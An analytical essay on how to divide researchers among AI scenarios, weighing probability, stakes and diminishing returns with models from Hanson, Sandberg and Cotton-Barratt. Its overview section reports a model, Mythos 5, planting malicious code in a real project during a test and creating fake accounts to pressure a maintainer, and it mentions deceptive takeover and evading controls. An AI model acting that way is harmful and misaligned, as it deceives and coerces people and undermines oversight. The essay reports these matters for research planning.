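# How to divide research effort among competing AI futures

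## The question and the AI futures it concerns

Artificial intelligence could reshape the world in several quite different ways, and only a limited number of researchers study what would follow. Deciding how to divide their effort among these possibilities is an allocation problem, like those economists face when they divide a budget among uncertain projects, or philosophers of science when they ask how many scientists should work on each of two rival theories. For AI, the effort is divided among scenarios, each a description of one way AI could transform the world that is specific enough to study.

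Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, ran into the problem in 2016, just after publishing a book about a world run by brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. He kept meeting people who were angry with him for studying what they considered the wrong scenario, because they expected human-level AI to come from ordinary computer code, including machine learning. Hanson replied in *Idea Talkers Clump*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He guessed that ordinary AI got at least a hundred times as much attention as emulation, but he very much doubted that it was a hundred times as likely to come first. He offered a bet at ten to one, in which he would collect $1000 if emulations came first and pay $100 if other AI did.

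Hanson breaks even on that bet if emulation has a one in eleven chance (about 9 per cent) of coming first. A hundred-to-one split of attention leaves emulation with about 1 per cent. So if he was right about both the odds and the split, emulation was getting roughly a ninth of the attention its probability alone would justify.

Both numbers are rough. The hundred is a guess, and it combines companies, demos and press coverage with serious study of what the technology would do to society, which is the only part that resembles Hanson's own work. When Anders Sandberg, who had co-written a technical roadmap for emulation, took up the argument in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, he described the hundred as a ratio of people working on each scenario. The ten is better read as a limit than as an estimate, since someone who offers a bet usually thinks the true odds are more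 favorable to him than the odds he offers. Hanson also argued that diminishing returns call for a spread more even than the probabilities, but he withdrew that claim in a note under the post after Owen Cotton-Barratt reminded him that with logarithmic returns the best spread is proportional to the probabilities. His complaint holds without the claim, because at ten to one a proportional spread would still have given emulation far more effort than it had.

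### Three scenarios

Agentic misalignment means AI systems acting on their own initiative towards goals that their developers or users did not intend. Much of the existing work on catastrophic risk, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), concerns a misaligned system that acts abruptly, perhaps after a period of deception, to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Researchers can already study smaller cases. In July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried during a cybersecurity test to slip malicious code into a real software project, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026). For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in simulation, ran the model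 through it again and read its reasoning. They found that it often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) surveys other work on this scenario, including examining the internal components of models for signs of worrying behaviour, using some AI systems to oversee others, and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model could not get around the controls on it.

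A brain emulation, or em, is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think as that person does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary can write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it was missing. In the world of Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), employers train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Competition pushes almost all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware, the economy doubles every few weeks, and humans lose most jobs but live comfortably at the margins. Research on the scenario comes in two largely separate kinds. In the first, neuroscientists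 and engineers record the activity of living brains, map the wiring of dead ones slice by slice, and try to build working models from the results. In the second, Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and applies standard economics, physics and social science to one detail after another, picking the likeliest option where one stands out and often the simplest where none does. He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive. That assumption is much harder to accept after a decade of machine learning.

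In the gradual automation scenario, AI replaces human work and decisions step by step, and people lose influence without any takeover. Kulveit and colleagues call this outcome gradual disempowerment. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well in large part because they depend on people. Pay for labour accounts for around 60 per cent of American output, and governments rely on their citizens' taxes and on soldiers and police who can refuse an order. If machines do all this more cheaply, that dependence ends, and some of the obvious remedies backfire. For example, if a state taxes AI profits and hands out the money, its citizens depend on it, but it no longer depends on them. This could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Researchers on this scenario look for ways to measure human influence, such as the fraction of major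 corporate decisions that AI systems make or the complexity of legislation. They also try to find the tipping points and design countermeasures, from taxes on AI revenue to AI delegates that represent a person's interests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's everyday use of language models. There are now enough accounts of this type that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats them as a class and notes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technical progress.

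Hanson's comparison does not match these three exactly. His "ordinary AI" covers both agentic misalignment and gradual automation, because the same machine-learning systems could bring about either or both. Emulation competes with them mainly over which arrives first, though *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists it as a separate route to human-level AI, with its own technical bottlenecks. The overlap matters when assigning probabilities. Sandberg's model, for instance, assumes that exactly one scenario comes about, so the probabilities sum to one. That assumption is reasonable for which kind of AI comes first but not for misalignment and gradual automation, because a world could easily suffer both, and Kulveit and colleagues think that success against one would not be enough to prevent the other.

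### Likelihood, stakes, effort and marginal value

Arguments about who should study what tend to confuse four quantities: how likely a scenario is, how much is at stake in it, how much effort it already gets, and what one more researcher would add given how many are already at work. Economists would call the last the marginal value of a researcher. Hanson's critics argued more or less directly from likelihood to effort when they said he shouldn't be studying emulation because it probably won't come first. His reply concerns marginal value, and it can be correct even if the critics are right about the likelihood.

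An extra researcher can do more good working on the less likely scenario, as an invented example shows. Suppose scenario A has a 50 per cent chance of happening and a thousand researchers, while scenario B has a 5 per cent chance and ten researchers, with equal stakes. One more person on A would raise the chance of a good outcome, if A happens, by one in 100,000. One more person on B would raise it, if B happens, by one in 5,000. Multiplying by the probability of each scenario gives one in 200,000 for A and one in 100,000 for B, so the newcomer does twice as much good on B, although it is a tenth as likely. But if the newcomer on B would raise the chance by only one in 20,000, with likelihood, stakes and headcount unchanged, the product for B falls to one in 400,000 and the newcomer does more good on A.

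Each of the four is hard to pin down for a different reason. Likelihood depends on how detailed the scenario is. In a passage quoted in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, Hanson puts the chance that his exact scenario happens at "much less than one in a thousand", but he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 10 per cent of future situations. Both can be true because theIInd estimate covers a broader range of futures. Adding detail to a scenario lowers its probability, so comparing likelihoods is only meaningful for scenarios of similar breadth.

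The stakes of a scenario are hard to judge in advance because people learn about them partly by doing the research. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson suggested that effort should go roughly in proportion to probability, with "some kicker for extremity of consequences", but he wanted this extra weight to stay tentative, since nobody knows how extreme a scenario is until someone has explored it. His caution has some merit. Gradual automation can look like a labour-market problem at first, and it took considerable argument about states and culture to make the case that it might end in a permanent loss of human control. But a takeover by misaligned machines looks extreme before anyone has done any research, and it would be odd to ignore that when assigning the first researchers.

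Estimates of research effort depend on whom you count. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the aims of brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even if overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. These figures cover people trying to build emulations and don't show how many study what emulations would do to society. Estimates also depend on the group used for comparison. Hanson told AI Impacts that serious researchers on AI risk were a tiny share of the world, while people preoccupied with AI risk were a huge share of those willing to think seriously about the future. He objected mostly to the second share, and would have been content with a hundred researchers on AI risk if everyone else who thinks about the future worked on other topics.

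Marginal value should guide a person's choice of topic, but it is also the hardest quantity to observe. Hanson thinks the first people to study a scenario pick the easy results, and he reports sharply diminishing returns even within the work on his own book. He concedes that some topics need a critical mass of people before anyone makes progress, though he saw little evidence of that in his case, and other topics may differ. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. That could mean the next researcher has a good chance of finding the first useful idea, or equally that a lone researcher can make very little progress on the problem.

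### Belief and pursuit

Some of the anger at Hanson probably comes from confusing two attitudes a researcher can take to a hypothesis: believing it, which means thinking it true or at least likelier than its rivals, and pursuing it, which means working on it. Hanson's book assumes that emulations come first, and a reader can easily take that for a simple forecast. He does seem to find emulation likely (he says so in his summary of the book), but his case for working on it requires only that emulation has a larger share of the probability than of the attention.

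An example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher shows why the distinction matters for a whole community. In the early 1770s almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly give off. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's "new chemistry" had replaced it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines the evidence shifting at a single moment. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the phlogiston theory has a degree of confirmation of 0.51 and the new chemistry 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an important experiment, and the figures swap. If all the chemists are rational, they all side with phlogiston in the morning and switch to Lavoisier's theory as soon as they hear the result.

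No individual chemist has made a mistake here. But a ruler who could assign chemists to theories, and who wanted the community to eventually reach the truth, would think this a terrible use of them. At every moment they are all working on the same theory, even though the two theories are almost equally likely to be true.

Kitcher finds that letting all the chemists believe the better-supported theory while some of them pursue the other doesn't solve the problem by itself. A chemist who only wants true beliefs of her own should also pursue the theory that is likelier to be true, because work on a probably false theory will probably lead to more false beliefs. Pursuing the weaker theory starts to look reasonable only when she sees herself as one member of a group in which others are already working on the stronger one. Kitcher's real-life example is Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept developing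 the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists appeared to have shown that no force could be large enough to move a continent. Du Toit may have been unreasonable to continue, but geology was better off because he did.

The analogy between the chemists and people who study AI futures is limited. The chemists face two rival theories, of which at most one is right, and they agree on the evidence to the second decimal place, but nobody has figures like that for misalignment or emulation. The chemists also want to find out which theory is true, whereas much of the value of studying an AI scenario lies in being ready if it happens. One could work out the wage structure of an em economy in great detail without learning much about whether ems will ever exist. In both cases, though, a group whose members each reason well can still divide its work badly.

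Two questions remain. The first is which distribution of researchers across the scenarios would be best for the community as a whole, which Kitcher calls the community optimum. The second is whether researchers who choose their own topics would come close to it. Hanson thinks they would not. He says most thinkers crowd onto whatever topics others have been discussing lately, rather than take up neglected ones, because having company reassures them that they have judged well. Kitcher is more hopeful, because he suspects that scientists who seek fame and prizes may sometimes distribute themselves better than scientists who care only about the truth.

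## Diminishing returns and the best spread of effort

The best division of researchers depends on how likely each scenario is and how quickly the returns to work on it diminish. Suppose a community has a fixed amount of effort and gives scenario i a share aᵢ of it, with the shares adding up to 1. Scenario i happens with probability Pᵢ. Work on it is worth u(aᵢ) if it happens and nothing if it doesn't, where the return function u gives the value that a given amount of effort yields. The best division maximizes the sum of Pᵢ u(aᵢ) over all scenarios.

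### The allocation rule

Imagine moving a little effort from one scenario to another. The community loses the first scenario's probability times the slope of the return function at its current share, and gains the same product for the second scenario. If the two products differ, a move in one direction or the other is an improvement. At the best division no improvements are left, so Pᵢ u′(aᵢ), the probability times the slope, is equal for all scenarios. (This assumes that returns diminish from the first researcher onwards. For topics that need a critical mass of people, the same condition can pick out the worst division instead of the best.)

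Calculating shares from the condition requires a specific curve. Economists often use the family u(a) = a^(1−r)/(1−r), where the curvature r determines how quickly returns diminish. The slope is a^(−r), so doubling the effort on a scenario divides the value of the next bit of effort by 2^r. At r = 0, returns don't diminish. At r = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm, whose slope is 1/a, replaces it.

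With this slope the condition becomes Pᵢ aᵢ^(−r) = λ, where λ is some number that is the same for every scenario. Solving for the share gives aᵢ = (Pᵢ/λ)^(1/r). The only job of λ is to make the shares add up to 1, so the best share is proportional to Pᵢ^(1/r). Here are three cases, with the division each recommends when one scenario is ten times as likely as the other:

| Returns | Curvature r | Best share proportional to | Best ratio at odds of 10 to 1 | Researchers on the unlikelier scenario, out of 1,000 |
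|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 1/2 | probability squared | 100 to 1 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | probability | 10 to 1 | 91 |
| Steeper | 2 | square root of probability | about 3 to 1 | 240 |

The derivation doesn't assume that exactly one scenario happens. Misalignment and gradual automation can both occur, and the rule still works as long as the value of research on one simply adds to the value of research on the other. That assumption is doubtful for this pair. If success against one doesn't prevent the other, as Kulveit and colleagues think, then work on each is worth more when someone has also dealt with the other, and adding their separate values leaves out this extra benefit.

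### Hanson's claim and Cotton-Barratt's correction

In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson gave an example of the claim he later withdrew. Even if emulation were only 1 per cent as likely as its rival, he argued, much more than 1 per cent of thinkers should study it.

Diminishing returns are the reason to spread effort at all, since with constant returns everybody should work on the most likely scenario. But they justify a spread *more even than the probabilities* only if r is greater than 1.

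To see why, suppose ordinary AI is ten times as likely as emulation and, under a proportional division, has ten times as many researchers. With logarithmic returns, further work on ordinary AI, if it happens, is worth a tenth as much as further work on emulation, if that happens. The tenfold probability exactly offsets this, so the proportional division is best. Cotton-Barratt, who had studied returns to research for the Global Priorities Project, based the correction on this result. With square-root returns, having ten times as many researchers cuts the value of further work by a factor of only about 3.2, so the community should shift more effort to ordinary AI. With r = 2 the factor is 100, so extra effort is more valuable on emulation and Hanson's original claim holds.

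In his 1 per cent example, the right share of thinkers to work on emulation would be about 9 per cent with r = 2, about 1 per cent with logarithmic returns, and 0.01 per cent with square-root returns.

The correction also affects his main complaint, that emulation was neglected. If the ten-to-one odds in his bet were the true odds and returns grew with the square root of effort, the hundred-to-one split of attention he objected to would be the right division. With logarithmic returns, emulation should have had 91 of every thousand researchers, but it had about 10. Hanson and his critics could therefore agree on the odds and the headcounts and still disagree about whether emulation was neglected, if they assumed that returns diminish at different rates.

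I wouldn't lean too hard on the logarithmic case for very small fields, either.

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as effort approaches zero, which would make a scenario that nobody had studied infinitely bad. But people would not arrive in a world of emulations entirely ignorant, because neuroscience and ordinary economics already apply to it. Suppose that in each scenario this background knowledge is equivalent to a tenth of the community's total effort, so that returns are the logarithm of 0.1 + aᵢ. The rule then makes 0.1 + aᵢ proportional to probability, and if one scenario is ten times as likely as the other, the best division of effort is 109 to 1. A modest amount of background knowledge therefore changes the logarithmic recommendation to roughly the division Hanson complained about.

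### What a wrong division costs

Sandberg shared Hanson's intuition and built a model to test it. In *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* he gave each scenario a share of effort proportional to its probability raised to a power α, and set the payoff to the square root of the share given to the scenario that occurred. An α of 0 splits effort evenly, 1 makes shares proportional to probability, and higher values favour the likelier scenarios more. For square-root returns, the best α under the allocation rule is 1/r = 2.

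In his simplest case there are two scenarios, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The community knows p before it divides its effort. Sandberg estimated the payoffs by random simulation, but this case is simple enough to work out exactly:

- An even split always pays √(1/2), or 0.707.
- Proportional shares pay p√p + (1 − p)√(1 − p), which averages 0.800.
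- Squared shares pay √(p² + (1 − p)²), which averages 0.812.
- Putting everything on the favourite pays 1 if the favourite happens and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.750.

Sandberg wrote that results like these don't "seem to fit Robin's or my intuitions at all". He blamed the assumption that the community knows the true probabilities, which real researchers don't. He also noted that favouring the likelier scenario beats an even split 75 per cent of the time. This follows from the set-up, because any tilt towards the likelier scenario does better whenever that scenario happens, which on average is three times in four.

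Proportional and squared shares give surprisingly similar expected payoffs. Suppose the more likely scenario has probability p = 0.7. Proportional shares are 70 and 30 per cent, and squared shares are about 84 and 16 per cent, so switching to squared shares moves nearly half of the less likely scenario's researchers to the other. This raises the payoff by 0.082 if the more likely scenario happens and lowers it by 0.154 if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, the gain is 0.058 and the loss is 0.046, which almost cancel. This is typical near any smooth optimum. The last researchers to move would have contributed almost as much where they were, so the expected payoff lost to a small error grows with the square of the error.

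The loss from a poor split can also be measured in researchers. With square-root returns, a community that splits its effort evenly does as well on average as an optimally divided community 76 per cent its size. The figure is 97 per cent for proportional shares and 85 per cent for putting everyone on the favourite. An even split therefore wastes about a quarter of the researchers, but choosing between proportional and squared shares hardly affects the total return, even though it can change the number of people on an unlikely scenario by a factor of nine.

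The division of effort matters more when there are many scenarios. Sandberg also tried a hundred, with randomly drawn probabilities, and reported similar behaviour at lower payoffs. The average payoffs work out at 0.100 for an even split, 0.132 for proportional shares and about 0.14 for squared shares, so the best division now beats the even one by 40 per cent instead of 15. Putting all the effort into the likeliest scenario yields only 0.052, about half as much as the even split, because that scenario usually doesn't happen. Squared shares are also risky, since in about two cases in five an even split would have put more effort into the scenario that came about.

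Sandberg thought that a logarithm would have made the optimum even flatter. He was right about spreading effort too evenly, since an even split between two scenarios would then waste about 18 per cent of the researchers instead of 24. But the optimum becomes sharper when effort is too concentrated, because under a pure logarithm the loss grows without limit as the number of researchers on any scenario approaches zero.

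He also expected the choice of division to matter more if returns diminished more slowly. A study of American professors fits that, although it concerns how resources are divided among researchers rather than topics. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) asked professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or less administration, and inferred from the answers how productive each expected to be. Within major fields, researchers at the 90th percentile were estimated to be about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. The model assumes that each researcher has constant returns to funding and time combined, and implies that reallocating the two could raise total scientific output by about 160 per cent. The three economists treat their results as plausible upper bounds, and the answers came from hypothetical choices.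 Still, when producers differ that much and returns barely diminish within each one, a bad allocation can greatly reduce output.

### Adding the stakes

When scenarios differ in how much is at stake, the community should maximise the sum of PᵢVᵢ u(aᵢ), where Vᵢ is the value at stake in scenario i. By the same derivation, the best share of effort for each scenario is proportional to (PᵢVᵢ)^(1/r). Because this share depends only on the product of probability and stakes, a scenario that is a tenth as likely as another but has ten times as much at stake should get the same effort, whatever the curvature. Vᵢ includes only the value that research could change, so a catastrophe that no research could avert adds nothing to it.

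Hanson suggested to AI Impacts that effort be divided by probability, with a "kicker" for extreme consequences. Under the rule for the best spread of effort, this kicker can affect the division as much as the probabilities do, though its name makes it sound small. With logarithmic returns, ten times the stakes justify ten times the effort. With square-root returns, they justify a hundred times the effort.

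He kept it small for two reasons. First, he doubted that the stakes differ much between scenarios. Machines might abandon our values, but human values have also changed enormously over history, and he saw no guarantee that our biological descendants would keep ours. If all scenarios had equal stakes, V would drop out of the rule. Second, an estimate of importance multiplies several very uncertain quantities, including how extreme the outcome is and how much anyone can influence it at each point along the way.

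The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a community that has to divide its effort before it learns the stakes should use their average. Suppose a scenario has a 10 per cent chance of mattering a hundred times as much as the others, and otherwise matters equally. On average it matters 10.9 times as much, and the rule uses that figure. Uncertainty alone is no reason to ignore it. Hanson must also claim that people tend to overestimate extreme stakes, which is quite possible for scenarios that became famous because they sound extreme. The harm from exaggeration then depends on the curvature. Overstating a scenario's stakes threefold multiplies its effort relative to the others by 9 with square-root returns, by 3 with logarithmic returns, and by 1.7 with r = 2.

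### How the futures are carved up

The rule can divide the same researchers differently depending on how the scenarios are listed. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely and returns follow a square root, so each gets 50 per cent of the effort. If the second scenario is split into two variants with a probability of one quarter each, the squared probabilities are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16, and the shares become two thirds, one sixth and one sixth. The second scenario's total share falls from 50 to 33 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the world. If it were split into ten equal variants, its total share would be 9 per cent.

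With r = 2 the distortion is in the opposite direction, and splitting the second scenario in two raises its total share to 59 per cent. Only proportional shares are unaffected by splitting, because the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole.

Hanson's comparison is open to this problem, because his "ordinary AI" includes both agentic misalignment and gradual automation. Suppose, for simplicity, that these are two separate scenarios, each with half of ordinary AI's probability. If ordinary AI is ten times as likely as emulation, the three probabilities are in the ratio 5:5:1, and with square-root returns the best efforts are in the ratio 25:25:1. The two kinds of ordinary AI together should then get 50 times as much effort as emulation, half the 100 times that was best when ordinary AI counted as one scenario. A critic could reply by splitting emulation as well.

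Usually one list of scenarios is better than another. Splitting a scenario in the model assumes that work on one variant is useless for the other, and that each variant has its own easy results. If the same work serves both variants equally well, they should be treated as one scenario, even if their descriptions differ. Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Research on how states depend on their citizens' labour probably helps with many versions of gradual automation, and less with a sudden takeover. Proportional shares are convenient because they avoid these questions, but that isn't evidence that returns are logarithmic.

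### What the real curve looks like

The theoretical case for logarithmic returns comes from Cotton-Barratt. He imagines a field with many separate problems whose difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and assumes that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. Suppose ten problems take about one year of work each, ten take about ten years, and ten take about a hundred. If researchers solve the easiest first, the first ten take about 10 years of work in total, the next ten take 100, and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch brings about the same benefit for ten times the effort of the one before, so total benefit grows roughly with the logarithm of total effort.

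The argument doesn't depend on researchers knowing which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt gets similar curves when researchers choose the problems with the most benefit per unit of effort, and roughly similar ones when they know nothing and work on every problem in parallel. He tested the parallel case with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. If returns were logarithmic, the value of further work should halve when total effort doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units. In his spreadsheet it fell by a factor of only about 1.4 with 100 problems, but by a factor of 1.9 with 200.

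Cotton-Barratt calls the distortion small in many cases. That is a fair description of returns, but the distortion can matter a lot for dividing researchers. A factor of 1.4 per doubling corresponds to a curvature of about a half. This is the square-root case, where the best division is a hundred to one instead of ten to one. He doubts that the distortion is common, since it arises from the field running out of problems, and real fields tend to open up new questions as they grow. He also warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and the study of emulation's social consequences is surely near its beginning. The approximation also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. That might be true of misalignment, where a reliable way to control AI systems could matter more than everything else in the field.

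Returns can diminish as failures accumulate, as well as when the easy problems run out. In the model of *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), unsuccessful work on an approach is evidence that the approach is bad, so the approaches with the least effort behind them are the most promising. A scenario with many researchers and few results may therefore be discouraging even if nobody has solved its easy problems.

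*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) examined data on drug approvals, historical research progress and experience curves, which track how costs fall as an industry gains experience. None of these is much like research on AI futures. Economists have estimated the curve more directly by measuring how much new knowledge increases with research inputs. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled many such estimates and found that 1 per cent more input yields about 0.2 per cent more knowledge, with some signs of publication bias. If value is proportional to knowledge, that means a curvature of about 0.8, and at odds of ten to one the best division would be about 18 to 1. The estimates tend to be higher when studies measure research by labour instead of money, which would lower the curvature and shift the best division further towards the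 favourite.

Other fields give quite different answers. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates the percentage by which output eventually grows for each 1 per cent increase in research input. Its estimates are about 0.25 for the productivity of the American economy and 0.83 for the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish. For four other kinds of software, the central estimates range from 1.1 to 3.5, which would mean increasing returns. If value is proportional to output, the first two estimates imply curvatures of about 0.75 and 0.17 for dividing effort. But the data are weak. The paper could not rule out that its measure of research had no effect on American productivity, and each of the four software estimates rests on a single data point.

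Whether returns diminish also depends on how output is measured. In the conversion that Erdil and colleagues use for Stockfish, each doubling of efficiency is worth about 99 points of Elo, the rating scale for chess players, so returns that look nearly constant in efficiency are roughly logarithmic in playing strength. The debate over whether ideas are getting harder to find has the same problem. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead and found that firms get more of them per unit of research than they used to. An OECD review of the debate found considerable agreement that, in the data, steady research effort doesn't produce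 steady *proportional* improvement. Whether that counts as diminishing returns depends on whether a doubling is worth the same each time. Research on AI futures has no agreed measure of output, and counting papers would reveal little about how well prepared anyone was.

A community that doesn't know its curve can still ask how much it would lose by guessing wrong. For odds of ten to one, this table gives the percentage of researchers each division wastes, meaning how many could leave without any loss of expected value if the rest divided themselves in the best way:

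| Division | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 0 | 12 | 84 |
| 10 to 1 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| About 3 to 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |

If the curvature lies between a half and one, where Cotton-Barratt's models and the pooled estimate of Sequeira and Neves put it, dividing effort in proportion to the odds wastes at most 4 per cent, and Hanson's hundred-to-one split wastes at most 12 per cent. Hanson's split does very badly if the curve is steeper, but there is little evidence for that here. All these figures assume that the community knows the odds are ten to one.

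## How well the probabilities are known

Researchers can only estimate the odds of different AI futures, and some of their estimates may be close to guesswork. Sandberg therefore extended his model in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* to communities whose estimates are partly or completely wrong.

### Dividing effort with bad estimates

In the worst case, the probability estimates are random numbers unrelated to the truth, and an even split of effort is best. With two scenarios, an uneven split based on such estimates would favor the right one only half the time. Because returns diminish, the community would gain less from favoring the right scenario than it would lose from favoring the wrong one.

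For two scenarios and square-root returns, the cost of each division can be worked out exactly. The table gives the percentage of researchers that each one wastes, compared with the best possible use of the same information:

| Division | Estimates are exactly right | Estimates are pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 24 | 0 |
| Proportional to the estimates | 3 | 11 |
| Proportional to their squares | 0 | 22 |
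| Everything on the favourite | 15 | 50 |

Ignoring probability estimates when they are perfect wastes about as much as allocating effort by their squares when they are worthless. A community that can't tell whether its estimates are perfect or worthless does fairly well by dividing effort in proportion to them. This is never the best choice here, but it wastes at most 11 per cent.

Real estimates presumably fall somewhere between the truth and pure noise. Sandberg modelled them as a mix of the true probabilities, with weight β, and noise, with weight 1 − β. The community then divided its effort in proportion to these estimates raised to a power α. In his simulations the best α was roughly 4β, so effort should be roughly proportional to the estimates when the truth has a quarter of the weight, and to their squares when it has half.

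This fit does not hold up to β = 1, where the estimates are the true probabilities and the best exponent is exactly 2, while the fit gives 4. In the two-scenario case, the best exponent is roughly 2.8 when β is about 0.7, and then falls back to 2. It goes above 2 because a little noise pulls the estimates towards the middle. With β at 0.75, a scenario estimated at 30 per cent has a true probability of only about 23 per cent on average, and a higher exponent compensates for that.

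So the exponent in this model both corrects the estimates and divides the effort, but a community can do these separately. Its expected payoff depends only on the average probability of each scenario, given everything it knows. It should therefore adjust its estimates until they are right on average, and then apply the usual rule, however little it knows. For square-root returns, that means dividing effort in proportion to the squares of the adjusted estimates. A completely ignorant community would adjust all its estimates to the same number, so it would divide its effort evenly.

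Sandberg thought his results and the very large number of possible futures supported Hanson's view that people cluster too much on favourite scenarios. The noise results support Hanson's view only if people are more confident than their knowledge warrants. If someone's 90 per cent forecasts come true nine times in ten, uncertainty gives her no further reason to hedge. An even spread also depends heavily on how the scenarios are listed. For example, splitting misalignment into ten variants reduces emulation's share from a third to a twelfth.

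Nobody can measure β for AI futures, because the forecasts haven't been tested. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (RAND Corporation, early 2026) notes that forecasters have no track record on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines mainly as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It cites an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Those predictions were about dates, but people are probably not much better at forecasting which scenario will happen.

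### Paying to learn the odds

A community could also put some of its effort into finding out how likely the scenarios are. In Sandberg's version, it divides a share γ of its effort equally among N scenarios to estimate their odds, and uses the rest to work on the scenarios themselves. He assumes that the error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the effort behind it, and sets β = √(γ/N)/C, where a higher C means the odds are harder to learn.

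He gives the best exponent after learning as √(2γ/(NC²)), about 1.4β, but his own earlier fit would make it 4β. If his simulations used the lower figure, they divided effort too evenly and understated the gains from learning.

With a hundred scenarios, what learning is worth depends mostly on C:

- At C = 1, even the whole budget would raise β only to 0.1, so any effort spent on learning is a loss.
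- At C = 0.1, a quarter of the budget raises β to a half. If the community then squares its estimates, its payoff is nearly 6 per cent higher than from an even spread with no learning.
- At C = 0.01, 1 per cent of the budget is enough to reveal the true odds, and the payoff rises from 0.10 to about 0.14.

Sandberg concluded that a community should learn the odds if that is easy, start work on the scenarios immediately if it is hard, and not expect an enormous improvement either way. That seems right for two scenarios, where perfect knowledge of the odds is worth at most 24 per cent of the researchers. For a hundred scenarios the improvement is somewhat more than modest, since with square-root returns a rise from 0.10 to 0.14 is worth almost as much as doubling the number of researchers.

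The model also doesn't let researchers discover which scenario is under way; they can only learn how likely each one is. A community that knew which of a hundred scenarios was coming could put everyone on it and get a payoff of 1 instead of 0.14. Early evidence about which future has begun is therefore worth much more than better estimates of the probabilities, if it arrives in time to be used.

### Asking the experts

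The most direct attempt to get probabilities for competing AI scenarios is a survey that is now six years old. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent it to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to say how likely various scenarios were to explain it.

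There were five named scenarios. In the first, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. In the second, developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and these systems later fail catastrophically. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, so people permanently lose some of their influence. The fourth is a war made worse by AI, and the fifth is deliberate misuse of AI.

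The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each named scenario, and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". Individual answers varied widely, and for every scenario at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty one has about fair dice). *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, reports that their estimates of the overall chance of catastrophe ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent. It also reports that respondents were slightly more worried about scenarios close to their own field, with policy researchers giving more weight to war and misuse.

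The best division of effort depends heavily on whether a researcher uses the group's average probabilities or her own. The mean probabilities for the five named scenarios were all between 15 and 18 per cent. With square-root returns and equal stakes, the most likely scenario should get at most 1.44 times as much effort as the least likely. But a respondent who gave one scenario 70 per cent, and each of the other five options 6 per cent, would put 96 per cent of the effort into that scenario.

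Later surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show exactly how these probabilities have changed. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts. Many still saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but McLean found more opposition to this view than he had expected. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an agent that may escape control. Field didn't ask for scenario probabilities, but the two groups would probably give different ones. Someone who sees AI as a tool should find agentic misalignment unlikely, but could still expect gradual automation, which doesn't require AI systems to have goals of their own.

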